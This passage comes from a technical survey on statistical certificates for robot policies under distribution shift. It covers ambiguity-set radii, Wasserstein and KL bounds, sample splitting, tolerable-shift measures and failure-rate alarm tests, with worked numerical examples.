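An engineer needs separate data for finding the candidate and calculating $\alpha$. Suppose 50 steering rules each fail in 10% of environments, and the engineer tests each one in its own 100 random environments. The rule with the fewest failures will typically have about four. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate for four failures in 100 runs is 8.9%, which is below the true 10%. If the engineer uses the same results to choose a rule and calculate $\alpha$, the set excludes the true distribution about 70% of the time, despite its nominal 95% confidence.

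Testing the chosen rule in fresh environments restores the 95% confidence. Alternatively, the engineer can calculate each of the 50 bounds with 99.9% confidence, since 50 chances of error of 0.1% each add up to at most 5%. This also works for a list of candidate distances, but not for a matrix that can vary continuously. In that case, the engineer needs to split the data or use a correction such as that of Wu and colleagues.

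Splitting the data leaves less for each purpose. With 20 samples, Schuurmans and Patrinos' rule uses 3 to find the candidate and 17 to calculate the bound. With 1,000, it uses 741 to find the candidate and 259 to calculate the bound, because the bound is then already fairly tight and a better candidate helps more.

Work outside robotics has gone further in fitting the ambiguity set to the decision. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, use the loss to shape the set in portfolio and regression problems. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicts a new Wasserstein set for each situation and trains its radius partly on the losses of the resulting decisions. Training on these losses can favour a radius so small that the set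 excludes the true distribution. The method also trains with a calibration term, which encourages the set to include the true distribution but does not prove that it does.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses separate tasks for training, calibration and testing. It reports that learned radii can make the sets more reliable, but that better calibration alone doesn't consistently improve decisions. Good decision performance in tests is therefore weak evidence that a learned set is the right size, and good coverage is weak evidence that the set will improve decisions.

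### Using a learned distance for another policy

Suppose an engineer learns a distance from a policy that fails only on thick cylinders, and the distance ignores colour because this policy does. Painting every cylinder black is then a shift of size zero. This is harmless for the first policy, but a new policy whose camera can't see black cylinders would fail every time. If all the nominal cylinders are white and the engineer reuses the old Lipschitz constant, the certificate for the new policy could show almost no failures. The painted cylinders are inside the set, but the old constant doesn't limit their effect on the new policy's cost.

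DRAGEN reduces this problem by refitting the latent space to each new policy. However, a radius of 5 then describes a different set of shifts in each round, so bounds for two policies aren't directly comparable. To certify the final policy, an engineer has to freeze the latent space and remeasure the expected shift in it.

The cost-aware set for the delivery robot stays valid for another controller, but the resulting bound can be loose. The second controller fails mostly on wet floors, and the set allows wet floors to become much more common. The set gives this controller a bound of 12.9%, whereas applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the controller's average cost gives 4.8%. The set would have been a poor choice if the engineer had planned to use only the second controller.

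For a fixed list of policies, a safer distance is the largest difference in cost that any of them shows between two environments:

$$d(E,E')=\max_{\pi}\,|C(\pi;E)-C(\pi;E')| .$$

Every policy on the list then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as does any random choice among them, so one radius works for them all. But a long and varied list makes this distance much less informative. If costs are 0 or 1, and for any two environments some policy succeeds in one and fails in the other, then any two environments are a distance of 1 apart and the 1-Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

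## Setting the size of the set and checking it in use

A certificate needs a radius as well as a distance. The radius may have to cover both the sampling error, which arises because the sampled environments don't reproduce the nominal distribution exactly, and any change in the distribution between testing and deployment. More samples reduce only the sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most guarantees for distributionally robust methods use a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Such a radius protects against overfitting, but it would give a robot tested in a million environments almost no protection against a new site.

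For Wasserstein distances, the allowances for sampling error and deployment shift add. If the sample lies within $\varepsilon_N$ of $P$ and the deployment distribution lies within $s$ of $P$, a ball of radius $\varepsilon_N+s$ around the sample contains the deployment distribution. KL divergences don't add this way. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, but two such moves in the same direction give 2 nats, not 1.

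### Error from finite samples

In a box with $d$ dimensions, $N$ scattered points are roughly $N^{-1/d}$ apart, so most of the probability in the box must move about that far to reach a sample. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that above two dimensions, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks at this rate. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives bounds that hold for any sample size, with the confidence levels that a certificate needs. In six dimensions, halving the distance takes 64 times as many samples, though sets built from independent groups of parameters need fewer. In one dimension, the distance shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

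Even in one dimension, the radius of the set can be large compared with the shift the robot tolerates. For the cylinders, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. With confidence $1-\delta$, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the vertical gap between the sample's curve and the training distribution's curve to $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. The cylinders' radii span 1 m, so with 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, the sample lies within 1.4 cm of the training distribution.

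#### When the ball need not contain the truth

If the ball contains $P$, the bound is valid for every policy and every cost at once, which is much more than most certificates need. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the guarantee can hold even when the ball does not contain $P$, and that the smallest adequate radius often shrinks much faster than the rate above.

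Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough for a broad class of losses, in any number of dimensions. A ball of radius $\rho$ raises the average loss by about $\rho$ times the loss's slope. The sample average of a given loss is typically wrong by about $1/\sqrt N$, so a radius of that order covers this error, apart from a remainder of order $1/N$. With six parameters and a million samples, ignoring constants, the radius falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Earlier results at this rate either held only as the sample size went to infinity or covered special cases such as linear models. Gao's theorem still requires a loss with a bounded slope or a smooth gradient, which a collision indicator doesn't have.

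For a policy that is already fixed, an engineer can take sampling error out of the radius altogether. The Wasserstein dual bounds the cost under a shift of $s$ by $ts$ plus the average of $\varphi_t$, the highest cost an adversary can reach from each environment after paying $t$ per unit of distance. If costs lie between 0 and 1, so does $\varphi_t$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le ts+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varphi_t(E_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

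With 1,000 environments and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.9 percentage points, however many parameters an environment has. This figure assumes the engineer chooses $t$ before seeing the samples. Trying 20 values and keeping the best raises the term to 5.5 points. The PAC-Bayes certificate of Majumdar and colleagues works similarly for KL, estimating the average of $e^C$ from samples without putting a ball around the data.

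#### Bounds that depend on the data

An engineer who wants one set for many future policies still needs a ball that contains $P$. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, calculate its radius from the samples instead of using a rate that has to hold for every distribution:

1. Divide the possible outcomes, which must lie in a known bounded region, into $M$ cells with one representative point each.
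2. Count the samples in each cell, and calculate a confidence interval for the cell's true probability.
3. Find the largest transport cost between the observed cell shares, placed at the representative points, and any distribution that agrees with all the intervals.

If the data cluster tightly, small cells can hold most of the probability, and the radius is small even in many dimensions. On MiniBooNE, a physics data set with 50 dimensions, 100 representative points gave a 2-Wasserstein bound of 0.5, while existing bounds for the full sample of more than 100,000 points gave over 11. The general rates are tight for the worst distributions, and Figueiredo and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for them. The intervals are also valid only if the cells were chosen without using the counted samples, so an engineer who finds the cells by clustering needs separate data for that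 step.

#### Why a KL ball around a sample fails

The KL divergence between a finite sample and a continuous distribution is infinite, however large the sample, because the sample puts all its probability on single points. Zeng and Lam make the same point about f-divergence balls in general in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Total variation is finite but always 1, its maximum, so a ball around the sample includes the true distribution only if it includes every distribution.

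If the engineer instead centres the ball on a fitted density, the radius must also cover the fitting error. Bounding this error in KL divergence usually requires assumptions about the tails.

A finite list of conditions avoids the continuity problem, but the KL divergence of the true distribution from the observed one is still infinite if a rare condition never appears in the data. If 1% of floors are oily, 100 observations contain no oily floor 37% of the time. Zeng and Lam give a chi-square radius for finite lists, which is 0.019 for three floor types, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence. But their theorem requires a minimum sample size that grows rapidly as the rarest outcome gets rarer, and for these floors it is more than a hundred billion observations.

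Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by centring the KL ball on the unknown $P$. This is usually the better approach for KL certificates, because the engineer doesn't have to estimate a whole distribution.

### Change between test and deployment

An engineer can't tell from data from the nominal distribution how much the next site will differ. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible under arbitrary unknown shifts, so they assume the engineer knows either the size of the shift or its direction. In their analysis, a Wasserstein radius works better when the size is known. When only the direction is known and the engineer underestimates the size, it can be better to fix an acceptable loss and minimize how fast the loss grows with distance from the nominal distribution. Their tests used inventory problems rather than robots.

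Li and colleagues also show why the best radius for training may be too small for certification. Enlarging the ball brings it closer to the deployment distribution but makes the trained policy more cautious, and past some radius the extra caution hurts performance more than the extra protection helps. A policy trained with a ball that excludes the deployment distribution can still perform well there, but the ball's bound does not apply.

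#### Estimating the shift from deployment data

The most direct approach is to measure the new site. An engineer who records the cylinder radius in 1,000 environments there knows its distribution to within 4.3 cm in 1-Wasserstein distance, with 95% confidence. If the observed shift is 11 cm and the training distribution is known exactly, a set with a radius of about 15 cm contains the new site's distribution with the same confidence. Two samples of this size typically lie about 1.4 cm apart even when the distribution hasn't changed, so small estimated shifts may be noise.

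This is worthwhile because the engineer can measure cylinders without running the robot. If the engineer already has 1,000 independent robot runs from the new site, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure rate there to within 3.9 percentage points. An ambiguity set then adds nothing for that policy unless the site may change again.

#### Using engineering tolerances

An engineer can use physical limits to choose the size of the set before anyone visits the site. If a supplier guarantees that each cylinder's radius is within 2 mm of its nominal value, the shift is at most 2 mm in $W_\infty$, and therefore in $W_1$ too. Under the illustrative failure rule, the worst-case failure rate is 4.5% in the 2 mm $W_\infty$ ball and 9.3% in the 2 mm $W_1$ ball, so the engineer should use $W_\infty$.

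For changes in frequency, the corresponding knowledge is a limit on how much more common any condition can become. If no condition becomes more than twice as common as in testing, the KL divergence is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but a KL ball of that radius allows a failure rate of 43%. Applying the limit directly bounds the failure rate at twice 4.4%, or 8.8%. Converting the limit into a radius loses most of the information in it, because the ball also contains distributions in which some conditions are more than twice as common.

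An adaptive controller can also enforce a radius for the robot's own state, but not for its surroundings.

#### Comparing past sites

A company that has already deployed robots can measure how much its sites differ. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, stress that distributions change between locations and over time, and that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. Their s-value uses KL divergence to measure how sensitive a statistical estimate is to such changes.

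An engineer can set the radius from past sites using the ranking argument from conformal prediction. Suppose the engineer measures the distance from $P$ to each of nine past sites and sets the radius to the largest, 6 cm. If the new site is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it exceeds 6 cm with probability at most 10%. Reducing this to 5% takes 19 sites, and sampling more environments at the same nine sites does not help.

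The argument fails if the company chose its easiest customers first. It also fails if $P$ is the pooled data from the same nine sites, because each old site is then partly compared with itself and looks closer to $P$ than a new site would.

#### The trap in estimating the shift from scores

Several of the conformal certificates described earlier use a radius estimated from scores, such as a robot's largest distance from its planned path. This radius is easier to estimate because a score is a single number, but an engineer can learn little from it about shifts in anything else. Suppose a drone used to pass an obstacle on the left and now passes it on the right. The distribution of clearance scores could stay the same, while the total variation distance between the old and new trajectory distributions would be 1. If the engineer later added a requirement about the space on the right, the old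 radius would give no information about it.

The estimate also relies on deployment data, but the ambiguity set was used because those data were missing. With the 1,000 shifted flights that Zhao and colleagues used in the F-16 example, ordinary conformal prediction could have set the margin without any allowance for shift. Before deployment, the engineer can instead bound the shift in the environments and use that to bound the shift in the scores, as with the robot arm and the displaced box.

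### The largest shift a robot can tolerate

When nobody can justify a radius, an engineer can turn the question round, set the highest acceptable failure rate, and find the smallest shift that could reach it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this the stability of a system. For a cost limit $y$ and KL divergence, it is

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\ge y\}=\sup_\lambda\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda c}]\}.$$

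As with the earlier KL dual, the right-hand side requires a search over one number. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) prefers this form because engineers can more easily decide how much error to tolerate than how large the set should be.

If the cost is 0 or 1, the smallest KL divergence that raises the failure rate from $p$ to $y$ is the binary divergence $\mathrm{kl}(y\,\|\,p)$. For the cylinders, with a nominal failure rate of 4.4% and a limit of 10%, it is 0.028 nats. To reach the same limit under the 1-Wasserstein distance, another 5.6% of cylinders must move over the threshold. The nearest ones are between 0 and 9 cm from it, and moving them takes an average of 2.6 mm over all environments.

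| Distance | Largest radius that keeps failures at 10% or less | Distance to the uniform test radii |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.028 nats | 0.082 nats |
| Chi-square | 0.074 | 0.185 |
| Total variation | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 2.6 mm | 110 mm |
| 2-Wasserstein | 13 mm | 117 mm |
| $W_\infty$ | 91 mm | 153 mm |

#### Reading the numbers

If the true shift is smaller than the tolerable radius, the failure rate cannot exceed 10%. A larger shift does not necessarily push it above 10%. The uniform test distribution is far outside all six sets, yet exactly 10% of its environments cause a failure. Making every training cylinder 5 mm thicker is almost twice the tolerable 1-Wasserstein shift of 2.6 mm, but it raises the failure rate only from 4.4% to 4.7%. A reviewer who sees "2.6 mm" might conclude that the robot is extremely fragile, but only a very selective shift of that size would raise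 the failure rate to 10%.

The numbers in different rows aren't comparable either, since nats and millimetres measure different things, but a reviewer can compare two policies under the same distance. The earlier policy that fails on cylinders thinner than 0.116 m has the same nominal failure rate and therefore the same KL figure, but its 1-Wasserstein figure is only 0.8 mm.

To judge one policy on its own, the reviewer needs evidence about likely shifts. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the defense of the link between smoking and lung cancer, in which scientists showed that a hidden cause would have to be implausibly strong to explain the link away. Making the same argument for a robot requires knowing which shifts are implausible. A tolerance of 2 mm would be enough to judge a 1-Wasserstein radius, but the reviewer cannot judge a number of nats without something to compare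 it with.

A reviewer should also ask how many test runs the figure is based on. If 44 of 1,000 runs failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.6% with 95% confidence, which would reduce the tolerable KL radius from 0.028 nats to 0.015. The figure is harder to estimate for graded costs with long tails. If costs follow an exponential distribution and the limit is four times the mean, halving the error in the stability estimate takes about 16 times as much data, and Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this. A robot that truly never fails under $P$ has an infinite KL figure, but this gives no assurance about conditions that never occurred in testing.

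Namkoong and colleagues give some evidence that the measure helps compare designs. Two models trained to predict health-care use had almost the same accuracy on data from 2015, but their accuracy differed sharply in later years. In the case studies, the designs with the highest stability kept performing well under real and simulated shifts.

#### Growing a safe region

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) apply a similar idea to starting states. They train a neural controller on a small region, test it on random starts and disturbances, add any failures to the training set, and enlarge the region when the tests pass. The final regions were about 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. Controllers from the last stage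 transferred to hardware better than those from the first, so Curcio and colleagues suggest using the region's size to measure readiness for deployment.

The certificate limits the failure probability when starts are spread evenly over the region. About 460 runs without a failure give 99% confidence in a limit of 1%. But the robot may fail from every start in one small corner, and a site where runs usually begin in that corner could have a much higher failure rate. A large region therefore doesn't mean the robot can tolerate a large shift in the distribution of starts.

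### Treating a broken bound as evidence of shift

The deployment distribution may lie outside the set even if an engineer chooses the radius carefully. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the certificate as a detector. If the robot fails more often than the certified rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, the environments have probably changed in a way that matters for the task.

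They start from a PAC-Bayes bound $\bar C$ on the policy's expected cost under $P$. The usual bound covers an average over many random policies, so checking it would mean running many policies in each new environment. Farid and colleagues instead use a version that covers a single policy drawn from the distribution. After $n$ independent deployment runs with average cost $\hat C$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

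$$p\text{-value}\le\exp\!\big(-2n\,\max(\hat C-\bar C,\,0)^2\big).$$

The $p$-value is the probability of an average at least this high if the expected cost were no higher than in training. A second detector subtracts an allowance for chance from $\hat C$ and raises an alarm if the result is still above $\bar C$. Both detectors can also use a lower bound on the training cost to report that the robot is doing no worse than in training. They return "unknown" when the data support neither conclusion.

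#### A test by hand

Suppose a certificate limits failures to 15%, and the robot fails in 9 of its first 30 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a $p$-value of at most 0.26, which is no evidence of a shift, but this bound is loose because it must hold for any cost between 0 and 1. When the cost is always 0 or 1, as it is here, the engineer can use the exact binomial probability of 9 or more failures in 30 runs at a 15% failure rate, which is 0.028. At a significance level of 5%, the exact test raises an alarm at 9 failures, while a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 12.

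If the certificate itself has 99% confidence, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 6%. An alarm may also come from runs that aren't independent, such as thirty in one oily aisle on one afternoon, or from changes made to the robot since the certificate was issued.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. The exact test misses the change 43% of the time if the failure rate has doubled to 30%, and 87% of the time if it has risen only to 20%.

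What an engineer can learn from a high failure rate also depends on which kind of bound is tested. With 10,000 training environments, Majumdar and colleagues obtained an ordinary certificate of 6.6% for one policy and a robust certificate of 18.5% for another. A failure rate above the ordinary bound is evidence of some harmful shift, while a rate above the robust bound is evidence of a shift larger than the 0.0819 nats that the certificate covers. The robust policy failed in 8% of the test environments, so the failure rate in a batch of test runs would rarely exceed its bound. If a policy with the ordinary certificate also failed 8% of the time after a shift, it would take roughly 2,000 runs to distinguish that rate from 6.6%.

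#### The experiments

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp 500 mugs in simulation and reported a bound of 10% on its failure rate. The published formula adds at least 14 percentage points for 500 mugs, so the reported figure presumably comes from a tighter version of the bound. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detectors raised an alarm after four grasps in simulation and three on the real arm. They also raised an alarm when the area in which the mugs appeared was widened to 0.4 m across in simulation and 0.5 m on the real arm.

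In the second task, a small drone avoided cylinders by using a depth image to choose one of several recorded manoeuvres. Farid and colleagues compared their detectors with two standard ones, which look for low confidence in the neural network's outputs. In environments with only four obstacles, the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training. The standard detectors raised an alarm on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, and the new ones on 0.1%. Someone who wants to know about every change in the surroundings would prefer the standard detectors, but those alarms are unhelpful for a certificate on cost.

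On the real drone, the new detectors raised an alarm when a fan blew at full strength, about 5 m/s. The depth images don't show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's outputs would have missed it. But with ten flights among more tightly packed obstacles, the $p$-value bound was about 0.19, too high for an alarm. These tests suggest that a handful of runs can reveal a large loss of performance but not a moderate one.

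#### False alarms and continuous monitoring

Farid and colleagues' theorem limits how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has got worse. They describe a 5% false-positive rate as the chance that an alarm is wrong, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If only 1% of deployments involve a harmful shift and the detector catches half of them, about nine alarms in ten are false at that rate.

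Their test also assumes a batch of runs whose size the engineer fixes in advance. Repeating it after every run makes a false alarm more likely. Wald's sequential likelihood ratio avoids this problem. For a certified failure rate of 15% and a suspected rate of 30%, the engineer starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each failure, multiplies it by 0.82 after each success, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true failure rate is at most 15%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. However, this method is slower to raise an alarm. Nine failures in 30 runs bring the score only to 8.7, and at a true failure rate of 30% the alarm takes about 40 runs on average.

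Either way, the robot must fail several times before anyone learns that the certificate no longer holds. Farid and colleagues proposed testing predicted costs instead, and *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) addresses the related problem of predicting failures in robots that rely on cameras. A predictor can give a warning before the robot fails, but a guarantee on its errors also comes from sampled runs, so the shift it should warn about may make the predictor itself less reliable.
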